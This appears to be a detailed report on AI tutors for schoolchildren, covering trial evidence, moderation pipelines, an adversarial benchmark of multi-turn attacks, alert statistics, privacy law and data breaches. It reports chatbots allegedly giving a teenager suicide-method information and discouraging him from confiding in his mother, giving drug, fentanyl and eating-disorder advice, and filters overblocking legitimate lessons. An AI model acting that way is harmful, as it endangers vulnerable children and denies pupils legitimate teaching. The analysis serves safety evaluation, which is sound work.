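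The pending results should show whether supervised AI tutoring improves scores on STAR Maths, a standardised test that Eedi did not write. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, which fixes a weakness of the 2025 trial. But the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), shows that the researchers chose the group sizes mainly to compare the two AI tutors with each other. They planned for 1,200 pupils, including 375 in each AI group and 225 with human tutors. If earlier scores explain half of the variation, as the researchers assumed, the margin of error for comparing one AI group with the human tutors would be about 0.12 SD. The trial could therefore find "no difference" even if human tutors had an advantage as large as the typical effect of an education programme.

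A larger trial started in September 2026 and runs for the whole school year. In *Bridging the Gap*, J-PAL, a research network that funds such trials, described a plan for about 5,900 pupils. By July the plan had grown to 15,000 pupils in 28 schools (Goel, 2026, *Bridging the Gap*). In each school, at least one year group uses Eedi and at least one does not. On Eedi, an AI tutor starts a conversation after a pupil gives a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for one.

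This trial can show whether a school gains from buying the whole package, but not how much of the gain comes from the language model, because the comparison classes don't use Eedi at all. The earlier trial found an effect of 0.30 SD for the platform, whose standard version relies on videos and practice questions. Even with 15,000 pupils, Goel expects the new trial to reliably detect only effects of at least 0.17 to 0.24 SD, because whole year groups differ for many reasons. It would probably miss an effect the size of Khanmigo's.

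### Where evidence is missing

The research gap is largest for young children. Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, told Getting Down to Facts that there is very little research on AI in early childhood. None of the student-tool studies for which the review lists grades includes pupils below fifth grade. The trials of an AI reading program for elementary pupils provide almost no evidence of how an hour a week would affect a seven-year-old's reading or persistence, because pupils used the program so little. LA School Report puts use at about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when pupils were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week.

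Apart from Khanmigo, few trials of language-model tutors have lasted longer than a semester, and the Stanford review's evidence of lasting gains comes from follow-up tests within about a week. Nobody has yet shown what happens to pupils who use such a tutor for several years and then have to manage without it. Harm to these pupils is what supporters of New York's moratorium fear most, and the existing trials neither confirm nor rule it out.

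Most trials test the tutor in supervised lessons, but much of pupils' use happens at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined that use indirectly, by analysing 3.2 million pieces of work done before and after the release of ChatGPT on ALEKS, a maths platform for pupils from fifth grade to college. It compared text problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter.

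After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests of what they remembered, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 75% right would now get about 69%. The study had no data on who used a chatbot, and four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. But a general decline in effort would have affected graph problems too, so copying from chatbots is the most likely explanation.

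A tutor with a good teaching strategy might reduce that copying, or pupils might ignore it and open another chatbot. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a trial in England that will study homework directly. Pupils aged 13 and 14 will use Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework for six weeks, while others get their usual support, and then take a test in class. Two related trials will compare science learning with and without AI, and one of them will include a test about three weeks later. All three are planned for the spring and summer of 2027, so their results will come too late for the recommendations New York expects in April.

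## Is it safe for a child to talk to?

Pupils who do their homework with a chatbot are often alone with it, and they can type anything. Some will ask for things no school would show them. A few will write that they want to die, or that somebody at home is hurting them. Others may come to prefer the chatbot's company, particularly if its design keeps them talking. Older algebra tutoring software rarely had these problems because pupils could type little except equations.

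### From homework helper to confidant

In the best-documented case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish, according to his parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and empty, and it offered to explore those feelings with him. By March 2025 he was using it for 3.7 hours a day, often until after 2 a.m. He died by suicide in April. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and advised him against confiding in his mother. His father told a US Senate hearing that they had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, but that it gradually became a confidant (Raine, 2025).

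These are one side's allegations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI denies responsibility, argues that the family quoted the chats selectively, and has given the court the full transcripts under seal. A California court has since combined several similar cases into one proceeding, and families were still pursuing their cases in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

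Adam used a consumer product and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so his case is little evidence of how often a school tutor would fail this badly. It does show how a homework tool ends up in such conversations. A student can type a geometry question or a confession into the same text box, and both go to the same model, which is available at 2 a.m. and never seems shocked.

A chatbot sold as a tutor can still be unsafe for a child. ArnoldIT's *AI and Kids* (2025), a second-hand account of a test by Forbes, reports that a homework chatbot called SchoolGPT gave instructions for making fentanyl. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026 for ages 13 to 17, combines study support with limits on talk about self-harm, romance and sex, according to Fortune (2026).

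### How a moderation pipeline works

Developers usually add software that checks both the pupil's messages and the model's replies. Suppose a pupil who is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 types, "I'm so stupid, I don't want to be here any more." The pupil may want to leave the lesson, or may be thinking about suicide.

1. The software checks the pupil's message first. A word list catches swearing, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, gives the message a score from 0 to 1 for self-harm, harassment, sexual content and so on. If this message scores 0.4 for self-harm, a threshold of 0.3 will stop it and a threshold of 0.5 will let it through.
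2. If the message passes, the model drafts a reply and the software checks the draft in the same way, since an innocent question can still produce an unsuitable answer.
3. If either check fails, the pupil gets a message that people wrote in advance.
4. If the category is serious, the software also alerts an adult.

*Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes an early version of a short GPT-3.5 chat for Rori, a maths tutor for pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. The chat was about the idea that people get better at maths through practice. It followed a set sequence of topics and ended after ten turns at most. Before pupils used it, 17 educators and designers tried to provoke it in 57 conversations. They objected to 39 messages, which the researchers used when setting the safety thresholds.

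When a pupil wrote something rude, the software removed the message from the text the model would read next and asked the pupil for a more suitable one. Threats, self-harm and sexual content about minors counted as high risk, and for these the software ended the chat, told the pupil that "a real person needs to look at this", and emailed the team.

From February to May 2024, 8,168 pupils sent 54,384 messages. The software flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000, in 27 conversations, and the researchers agreed that every flagged message needed correcting. Only one was classed as high risk, and that was a false alarm about a violent remark. The researchers found nothing objectionable in GPT-3.5's own messages, but it did not always respond adequately to pupils. In 40 conversations, a pupil wrote something that fell below the threshold for flagging but still called for a caution or correction, and in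 three of them the model ignored it or gave a vague answer.

This is good evidence that a short, structured chat can avoid producing unsuitable content. It is much weaker evidence about how the pipeline handles distress, because it never handled a confirmed crisis. Pupils sent only about six messages per conversation, on a topic that gave them little reason to confide. The classifier also had no category for neglect, so "nobody has been home since Friday" would probably have scored close to zero. The team reviewed the most recent and the riskiest conversations, so they could easily have missed a message like that.

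Ending the chat also leaves a child who has just described being hurt with only a prepared message until somebody reads the email. Levonian and Henkel still think this is more ethical than letting the model write its own reply, but they concede that it is not ideal and suggest connecting the pupil to a person in the same chat.

### What newer models do when a user keeps pushing

*EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tests a much wider range of conversations. It combines 13 ways that pupils and teachers use AI with 17 school topics (one of them a free choice) and 28 kinds of risk. Removing implausible combinations left 2,639 scenarios. In each one, a language model played a user with a hidden harmful aim, such as getting dangerous instructions by presenting the request as a science question.

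The user either sent one message, followed a script of at least five messages, or adapted to the tutor's replies for up to five turns. A reply failed if it served the hidden aim, even if it included a warning. The table shows failure rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | One message | Scripted conversation | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.0% | 14.8% | 28.6% |
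| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.7% | 26.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.2% | 57.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.2% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| Average of all ten | 29.9% | 38.3% | 53.6% |

The averages overstate the danger to children. In many failures, the model wrote a pupil's essay or made the work too demanding, and eight of the 13 uses are for teachers. Models failed in 80.3% of the scenarios about student cheating but 33.3% of those about harmful content, which covers self-harm, drugs, violence and sexual material. One in three is still far too many for a school, and harmful content was among the categories where failures rose three- to fivefold from a single message to an adaptive conversation.

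In a sample of 260 scenarios, models without a filter failed on harmful content 31.5% of the time. Adding ShieldGemma, a general-purpose filter, reduced this to 20.8%, and giving the same filter a list of education-specific risks reduced it to 3.3%. Telling the model that it was an educational assistant left the rate at 28.4%, so a developer who relies on a prompt for child safety leaves out the most effective protection in the test.

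Most of the ten models tested are small or cheap, so a supplier using one of the strongest models might see fewer failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the attacks, graded the replies and was one of the models tested, although two human annotators mostly agreed with its grades. The larger gap is that *EduZone* tests how models respond to users who are trying to get something harmful, and a child in distress may not ask for anything.

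Evidence on distress comes mostly from campaigners' tests of consumer chatbots. In 2025, ChatGPT gave advice on getting drunk and hiding an eating disorder to testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as 13-year-olds, according to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Of 638 harmful replies, 47% led to a follow-up message that encouraged more harmful behaviour, according to Education Week. When a user told Grok about combining hard exercise with an all-liquid diet, a warning sign of an eating disorder, Grok praised the "massive momentum" this could create, Education Week reported in January 2026. El Salvador plans to give Grok to more than a million pupils, though a school version might behave differently.

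### Missed warnings and blocked lessons

A lower threshold catches more children in danger, but it also blocks more ordinary lessons. A pupil studying the First World War has to read about poison gas, biology covers fertilisation, and an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* can hardly avoid discussing suicide. Levonian and Henkel mention that a pupil might ask whether it is okay to get pregnant before marriage, which is an honest question and may well be a personal one. A tutor that refuses to discuss these subjects teaches pupils that the subjects are shameful, and probably sends pupils to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

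*EduZone* cannot show how often filters block legitimate questions, because every scenario in it has a harmful aim. Suppliers should also test their filters on legitimate questions about war, reproduction, drugs and mental health, and publish how often the filters miss harmful messages and how often they block legitimate ones.

Giving the filter the pupil's lesson topic would prevent some mistakes, since poison gas is an expected subject in history but not in algebra. But the attacks in *EduZone* also used lessons as cover, so a filter that relies too heavily on the topic will let some of them through.

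Alerts have a further problem, because real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, 10,000 pupils each send 100 messages in a week, and 100 of the million messages come from a child in danger. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts its self-harm detector's accuracy at up to 99.8%. Suppose a detector catches 99.8% of the dangerous messages and correctly passes 99.8% of the others:

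Real alerts: 100 × 0.998 ≈ 100

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.002 ≈ 2,000

P(danger, given an alert) ≈ 100 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 5%

About 19 alerts in 20 would be false. A school with 1,000 of these pupils would get 210 alerts a week, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than ten hours. Staff who find that nearly all the alerts concern *Romeo and Juliet* will start to skim them, as supervisors may do with a tutor's drafts. A stricter threshold might cut the false alerts to 200 but miss 20 of the 100 real messages. More than a quarter of the alerts would then be real.

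Rori raised one false high-risk alert in 54,384 messages, a much lower rate than the 0.2% assumed here. However, its pupils were having short chats about practice, and nobody knows how many warnings its threshold would have missed.

Counting alerts per pupil can help. If false alerts fell at random, a pupil sending 100 messages in a week would have about a 0.1% chance of setting off three or more, so only about 11 of the 10,000 pupils would do so. In practice, a pupil writing about a war might set off several in one evening. Counting also misses the child who mentions abuse only once, so a person should still read any single message that looks serious.

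According to the complaint in Adam Raine's case, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph he sent, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If this account is right, a better detector might have caught the photograph, but the greater failure was that no person acted on the hundreds of earlier flags.

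### Attachment and design that keeps a child talking

A child can become attached to a chatbot through pleasant messages that a filter for dangerous ones would not catch. In a survey of 1,000 teenagers reported by DW, a third used chatbots regularly, and more than a third of those, or over one in ten of all the teenagers, said it was like talking to a friend. Among socially vulnerable users, nearly a fifth preferred talking to a chatbot over a person. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users have an unhealthy relationship with it. In a population of a million pupils, 1% would be 10,000 children.

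The Raines blame these design choices: a memory for personal details, human-sounding sympathy, flattery, and replies that invite another message. Milder versions of some of these are useful in a tutor. A tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes can choose better problems, and encouragement helps a nervous beginner. Rori ended every message with a question to keep the chat on topic.

The measure a supplier tries to maximise probably matters more than any single feature. Many pupils barely used Khanmigo or the AI reading program in the trials described earlier, so suppliers have a good reason to make tutors more engaging. But a supplier that judges success by minutes of use will count a lonely pupil's three-hour chat as a success. It would be safer to judge a tutor by how many problems pupils can solve without help.

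### What England asks of suppliers

England has the most detailed official requirements on these points. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for AI used in schools. An update on January 19, 2026, added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance, and whether they are legally binding is a separate question.

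The filtering standards cover ordinary text, images, several languages and common misspellings. Filters must take account of context and the pupil's age, and must work as well at the end of a conversation as at the start. Most models in *EduZone* did worse at the end. When the software blocks something, it should explain why in words the pupil can understand. The 2025 version let suppliers use additional filtering tools, but the new one requires filters inside the product. The law firm Stone King calls this a positive change, and it should spare schools from having to combine the product with separate filters.

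To keep pupils from becoming attached to it, a tutor should avoid "I think" and any name or character that suggests a person, except in short role-play with a teaching purpose. LearnLM had a human first name in the 2025 Eedi trial, which would not meet that standard. A tutor also should not invite personal disclosures or tell a pupil "You can trust me". The product needs time limits that a pupil can't bypass, but a teacher can override them and record the reason.

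The mental health section covers patterns of use as well as single messages. Warning signs include a sudden rise in requests for help, more use at night and phrases such as "no one will help". The tutor should always direct the pupil to a person and, in serious cases, notify the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. Much of what the Raines describe matches these signs, but the standards cover school products, and Adam was using his own account at home.

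The standards also say that supportive replies should be "non-validating", which presumably means the tutor should not endorse hopeless thoughts or delusions. A developer who reads the term too literally might build a tutor that responds coldly to a child who says a parent hit them, and that child might not tell anyone again.

The standards prohibit manipulation through flattery, guilt, pressure to keep up with classmates or any design meant to prolong use for revenue. They therefore treat sycophancy as a child-safety problem as well as a threat to accuracy.

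The department sets no maximum for missed warnings or false alerts. It asks for filtering that works "effectively and reliably" and for alerts within an "agreed timescale", so a school has to decide whether a message sent at 2 a.m. can wait until morning. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which consulted students about AI in schools, suspects that many tools now in use don't yet meet the new standards. Davies (2026) also says in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect what those students asked for.

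### Whether alerts turn a tutor into surveillance

A tutor that follows the English standards checks every message for signs of distress, records how long each pupil uses it, and reports on how emotionally they engage with it. Pupils who know this may stop asking about their bodies, their families or their mood. False alerts make the problem worse, because if staff question a pupil about a harmless story, the pupil will probably be more careful next time. Storing the flagged conversations creates further privacy risks.

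Supporters of alerts answer that schools already work this way. Levonian and Henkel point out that most school systems have rules on which disclosures a teacher must report. A tutor that does not report a disclosure of abuse would do less than the law often requires of a teacher. Altman has made a similar choice for ChatGPT, saying OpenAI will put "safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", according to The Public's Radio. The English standards also restrict monitoring data to authorised staff and forbid its use for any other purpose.

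That reply is convincing for alerts about suicide, abuse and threats, where a missed warning could lead to a death. It is less convincing for routine reports on every pupil's feelings, because the software examines everything a pupil types, including at home, while a teacher passes on what a pupil has chosen to tell them. A school could keep the alerts and drop the routine reports, but it would then miss some pupils whose attachment is growing slowly.

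Pupils should know before their first chat which messages an adult may see. Some will then keep things to themselves, but others may write to the tutor because they want an adult to find out. The alert should go to the safeguarding lead before anyone contacts the family, because the child may be afraid of a parent.

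## What happens to what pupils say?

A pupil's message can leave other copies besides the alert sent to the safeguarding lead. Suppose a 12-year-old solving 3x + 5 = 20 at home types, "sorry, was at the hospital again. is x = 2?" The tutor needs only the question to help, but every copy of the message also includes the hospital visit.

### One message, from laptop to training data

Anyone at home who can see the screen can read what a pupil types, and the school's monitoring software may record it if the pupil is using a school laptop. If pupils share a device, the next pupil may find the chat still open.

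The message then goes to the tutoring company. Encryption usually protects it in transit, but the company must decrypt it to use it. The company stores it with the pupil's account and builds a prompt from it, adding the problem, recent messages and perhaps the learner model. Engineers, support staff and safety reviewers may have access to it, often until the school's contract ends. A careless company may send the language model far more data than necessary, whereas Tutor CoPilot hid names and limited what it sent.

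The model provider needs the text for a few seconds to generate a reply, but providers often keep a copy for longer to look for abuse. In 2025, OpenAI kept text sent through its developer service for up to 30 days by default. A provider may also be unable to keep a promise to delete text. That year, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence.

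The tutoring company logs both the pupil's message and the tutor's reply. In England, the Department for Education expects products to record prompts and responses, but it sets no fixed period for keeping them. Backups may still hold a message after the company has deleted the main copy.

The teacher may see only a summary. The English standards call for reports that show how often each pupil gets the software to do the thinking and how much personal information each pupil shares, but not what the pupil wrote. The dashboard might flag this pupil for "personal engagement" without mentioning the hospital. That protects the pupil's privacy, but a teacher who sees the label without the reason could easily misread it.

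Months later, the company or the provider may use its logs to train a new model. A model's parameters change only in a separate training run, not when it answers a message. After that run, deleting the log does not remove the message's influence, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, writes that teachers often cannot tell whether what they upload ends up in training.

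### Why a chat is hard to make anonymous

A test score of 14 out of 20 reveals little about a pupil's home. A chat can reveal an illness, a family quarrel, a learning disability or a habit of working at 2 a.m., and a few such details can identify someone without a name. In a school of 1,000 pupils, suppose half are girls, one in six is in 7th grade, and one in 50 goes to hospital regularly (invented but plausible figures):

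1,000 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/50 ≈ 1.7

A classmate or teacher who read the "anonymous" chat could probably guess who wrote it.

Even removing names is difficult. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 tutoring sessions from a US platform that had used Presidio, a standard Microsoft tool, to remove identifying details. Presidio had missed 159 names. In simulated examples, it detected "hey Olivia" but missed "hey olivia", and pupils rarely use capitals. It also flagged maths as personal information. Of the 4,648 messages it had altered, 65% contained a wrong redaction, such as a long decimal labelled as a driving licence number.

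A language model can use context to tell a pupil called Riemann from the mathematician in "Riemann sums". *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. Small models and fixed rules first flag anything that might identify someone. A larger model, Gemma 31B, then reads most of the flagged items in context and decides whether to remove each one. The researchers tested the system on 100 chats from a platform with short, question-focused sessions and 100 from one with long lessons.

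| Method | Identifiers found: short chats | Identifiers found: long lessons | Correct redactions: short chats | Correct redactions: long lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | 82% | 91% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole chat at once | 77% | 39% | 96% | 98% |
| Two-stage system | 98% | 98% | 93% | 95% |

Gemini rarely removed anything by mistake but missed most of the identifiers in long lessons. The two-stage system missed far fewer and ran entirely on one powerful laptop, so no transcript had to leave the institution. But the 100 long lessons had about 1,445 messages with identifying details, and missing 2.3% of those would leave about 33, or one for every three lessons. A million similar lessons would leave about 330,000. On a harder set of short chats, which mixed real pupils' names with names from word problems, the system missed about one identifier in nine.

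*Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026), which describes an open collection of tutoring transcripts, reports finding about 98% of identifiers. The collection replaces names with invented ones instead of blanks, which limits the harm from a missed name because a reader cannot easily tell that a leftover "Olivia" is real. Pupils also reveal who they are in text they paste. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), which covers university students' chats with ChatGPT, reports that error messages sometimes contained a student's directory or account name.

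All these methods look mainly for names, addresses, schools and similar identifiers, so even one that removed every identifier would leave "was at the hospital again" in the transcript. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language-model agents to re-identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had published, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies similar attacks that use web search. Those participants were professionals, who usually leave more traces online than a 12-year-old, and Sparks notes that nobody has yet done this research on student data. Still, a school or company that publishes tutoring chats should assume that somebody who knows a pupil can recognise them from the chat.

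### The Canvas breach

In May 2026 Instructure disclosed a breach of Canvas, a platform that thousands of schools and universities use for coursework and messages. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the company said the stolen data included names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages between users.

The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools, the law firm Reed Smith reports. The group also claimed to have "several billions of private messages", but Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, had not confirmed the scale of the theft when TechRepublic published *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk*. The security company Trend Micro counts 8,809 affected customers in 50 countries.

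The attackers got in by sending malicious code to Canvas support representatives, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance. Support staff are a weak point for any tutoring company because they often need access to pupils' accounts. Instructure called the incident resolved on May 6, but the attackers struck again the next day. The company later reached an agreement with them and received "digital confirmation" that they had deleted the data, though nobody can verify the deletion.

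Canvas messages include requests for medical accommodations and private conversations with advisers (Trend Micro, *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach*). A criminal who knows about a child's hospital visits can write a convincing email to the parents. In October hackers also stole data on millions of current and former California pupils from ETS, which manages the state's testing services (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*).

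No theft of an AI tutor's chats on this scale seems to have come to light. The closest case is in Los Angeles, where an education startup with a district contract misused student data and put sensitive information at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*. A tutor's logs would probably resemble the Canvas messages more than test records.

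### What the law requires

The main US law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. A school can share records with a tutoring company without asking parents if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control of the records. The company may then use them only for that work. FERPA allows wider release of de-identified records only if nobody could reasonably identify a pupil from what remains, which is hard to achieve with chats. Teachers can break the law by accident. Sparks reports that Anthropic clarified in August 2026 that teachers who upload student work to its Claude for Teachers programme without their district's approval might violate FERPA.

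Families cannot sue under FERPA, so its enforcement depends on the federal government. *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) describes officials increasingly citing student privacy laws in disputes with districts over gender identity. These disputes show that the laws can have force, but they do little to limit what a tutoring company does with its logs.

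The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) covers children under 13. Companies must tell parents what data they collect, get parents' consent, let them review and delete the data, and keep it secure. The amended rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Dupree and Bates warn in *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* (2026) that companies that missed the deadline risk enforcement.

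Three of the changes matter for tutors. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which a talking tutor might collect. Companies cannot keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to disclose it to third parties, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* explains. They would need that consent to sell chats to a company that trains models. Passing a message to the provider that writes the reply is presumably part of the service, so it would not need separate consent.

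A school district can still consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education, K-12 Dive reports. The FTC had planned to write this exception into the COPPA rule, with conditions, but left it out to avoid conflicts with the Education Department's planned changes to FERPA, so the exception still rests on older guidance. COPPA also covers only children under 13, so a 7th grader may lose its protection halfway through the school year.

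The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it protect pupils of every age. A company must have a lawful reason to use personal data, may collect only what it needs (data minimisation), and may keep the data only as long as it needs to. It must also assess the risks before any high-risk use.

England's standards turn these duties into product requirements. A tutor should give pupils a privacy notice in language they understand, repeat it regularly, and tell them where their data goes. The supplier must not use personal data commercially, including for training, without confirming it has a lawful basis. The standards also treat pupils' work as the pupils' property. A supplier that wants to train a model on a 14-year-old's essay needs a parent's permission under copyright rules, even if it removes the name. The standards are guidance, but the data protection and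 copyright laws behind them are binding.

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in education since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and typing rhythm, so a tutor may not use a webcam to judge whether a pupil is bored. A tutor that reads "I'm so stupid" and offers an easier question is outside the ban because it uses only the pupil's words, although the GDPR still applies. Developers who want to detect frustration will have to rely on what pupils write and how they answer. A voice tutor that listened for signs of suicide risk might fall under the safety exception, but one that measured enthusiasm would not.

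### Filling gaps by contract

American teachers' unions have tried to get stronger protection by contract. In September 2026 Microsoft accepted a privacy standard from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). It defines student data broadly, including prompts, memory files and even keystrokes. Microsoft may not train models on this data, except for some safety-related data, and must report breaches within 72 hours. Students and customers control how long Microsoft keeps the data. Anthropic signed a similar agreement in November, which applies to its existing contracts with districts (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

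The Microsoft standard becomes enforceable once a district writes it into its own agreement, according to Fortune (2026). It also lets Microsoft use de-identified usage data to "improve products". Counts of clicks would carry little risk, but the evidence on tutoring transcripts is a good reason to keep chats out of this data. In Common Dreams, the children's advocate Josh Golin says the deal puts an unfair burden on schools, and that Congress and the states should have set standards for the whole industry. He is right that a contract with one company protects only that company's customers, though a district that needs protection this year can get it sooner through a contract than through a new law.

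### Memory against minimisation

A tutor that remembers a pupil's earlier mistakes can choose better problems and avoid repeating the same explanation. But data minimisation favours storing less, because somebody could steal or misuse any detail the tutor keeps. The Microsoft standard treats memory as a higher-risk feature that needs extra review, and the English standards allow a tutor to remember what pupils type only if it is directly relevant to learning or monitoring.

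Much of the conflict disappears if the tutor stores estimates of a pupil's skills and deletes the conversations. After the message about x = 2, the learner model might store "subtracting from both sides: 0.17". That record is enough to choose the next problem and contains nothing about the hospital. It is still personal data, and a low estimate could stay on file when the pupil moves to the next class, but stealing it would do much less harm than stealing the chat.

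The number 0.17 leaves out some information, such as the fact that the pupil understood the idea once the tutor drew a set of scales. Eedi's pending trial, which gives one of its two AI tutors information about pupils' past work, should help show how useful that information is. Until there is such evidence, suppliers have a weak case for keeping whole conversations for years.

Taken literally, the OECD's "no long-term memory" would require deleting the estimates as well, and the tutor would then have to recheck each pupil's skills. With the values used earlier, a pupil who knows a skill needs about three correct answers to show it, so rechecking 20 skills would take about 60 questions, or an hour at one minute each. That is acceptable once a year, after the summer, when pupils have forgotten things anyway, but not every month.

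Safety is a better reason to keep data longer. Adam Raine's parents describe warning signs that built up over months, and a system that deleted everything after 30 days would have missed much of that trend. A tutor could keep weekly counts of alerts after deleting most messages, and the school could keep the serious messages in its own child-protection records.

### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
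|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old chats, if there is a breach | Recent chats and copies already passed on | Harder to investigate complaints or do research |
| Contract barring training | Chats from becoming training data | Stored chats, and any uses the contract exempts | Negotiation, and audits to check compliance |
| Pseudonyms | The link between a chat and a name | Names and personal details in the text | The school must keep the key and match alerts to pupils |
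| Model run locally | Chats from an outside model provider | Logs on the school's or tutoring company's servers | Hardware, staff and often a weaker model |

Short retention probably gives the most protection for its cost, because it protects against hackers, careless employees and later changes of policy. If a pupil sends 100 messages a week, four school years of 36 weeks produce 14,400 messages. A 30-day limit would leave about 430 of them, or 3%, for a thief to take. A ban on training is also cheap for a school, but a supplier that breaks it may never get caught.

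Pseudonyms work best when only the school can link "pupil 4817" to a name. Software still has to remove names from the messages themselves, and during live tutoring it has only moments to do so. Zhang and colleagues' system took about 11 seconds per chat on their laptop, which is fast enough to prepare an archive for research, although a million chats would take that laptop about four months.

Running the model locally could make the tutor less safe in other ways. In safety tests by Park and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, two open models small enough for a school to run, both failed more often than GPT-5.6 Luna, though Gemma did far better than Qwen. A school without technical staff may also protect its server less well than a large provider would. For most schools, a strict contract with a good provider is probably the better choice for live tutoring, and local software makes more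 sense for cleaning transcripts before researchers see them.

### Consent when the school requires the tool

Consent means little if refusing carries a penalty. A parent who objects to an assigned tutor may have to choose between handing over a child's data and letting the child miss homework. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, such as with a public authority. In both England and the US, a tutor can be lawful without any parent's agreement. England's standards point suppliers to "legitimate interest" as the likely legal basis, which means weighing the need for the data against the child's interests without asking for consent. In the US, a district can consent on behalf of parents of children under 13.

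Schools can argue that they, rather than each parent, should decide whether pupils use the tutor. If five families in a class of 30 refuse, the teacher has to prepare a second lesson, and schools don't ask each parent to approve every textbook. But a tutor, unlike a textbook, can record what a child says about the hospital, so the case for letting the school decide is strongest when the tutor collects little and deletes it soon.

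A parent has a real choice when the pupil can get equivalent work and help another way, with no effect on grades. Some schools will not be able to offer this for the basic service, so the limits on collection and retention have to protect every child, including those whose parents never read the form. For uses the lesson does not depend on, such as adding a chat to a research collection or a training set, a school can ask the family separately, and the pupil loses nothing if the family refuses.

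## What proof is enough, and who must supply it?

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the paper on the 2025 Eedi trial, reports no harmful messages among the 3,617 that LearnLM drafted. A tutor that is harmful once in a few thousand messages could easily have the same record. If p is the probability that any one message is harmful, the probability of finding none in n messages is

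(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n clean messages, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is therefore about 3 ÷ n:

3 ÷ 3,617 ≈ 0.083%

At a million messages a day, that rate would mean about 830 harmful messages daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a supplier would need about three million messages with no harmful ones among them, or about 830 trials of that size. One person checking a message every ten seconds would need more than 8,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. A large service sends that many messages in three days, but only after its release.

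### What the calculation assumes

The limit of 0.083% holds only if somebody checked every message and would have recognised a harmful one. In the Eedi trial, tutors read most drafts only during live chats. If they noticed only half of the harmful messages, the limit doubles to 0.17%.

The calculation also treats messages as independent, like separate coin tosses. Messages in one conversation share a pupil and a topic, so ten harmless replies about fractions are only a little more reassuring than one. A common correction divides the number of messages by

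1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of messages per conversation and r measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and r = 0.2 (invented values), the 3,617 messages count as only about 1,290, and the limit rises to 0.23%.

Harm may also depend mostly on the pupil, for instance whether the child is in distress or enjoys provoking the tutor. The trial's tutoring group had only 74 pupils, so up to 4% of similar pupils could be of a kind that the tutor would fail. Among a million pupils, that would be 40,000.

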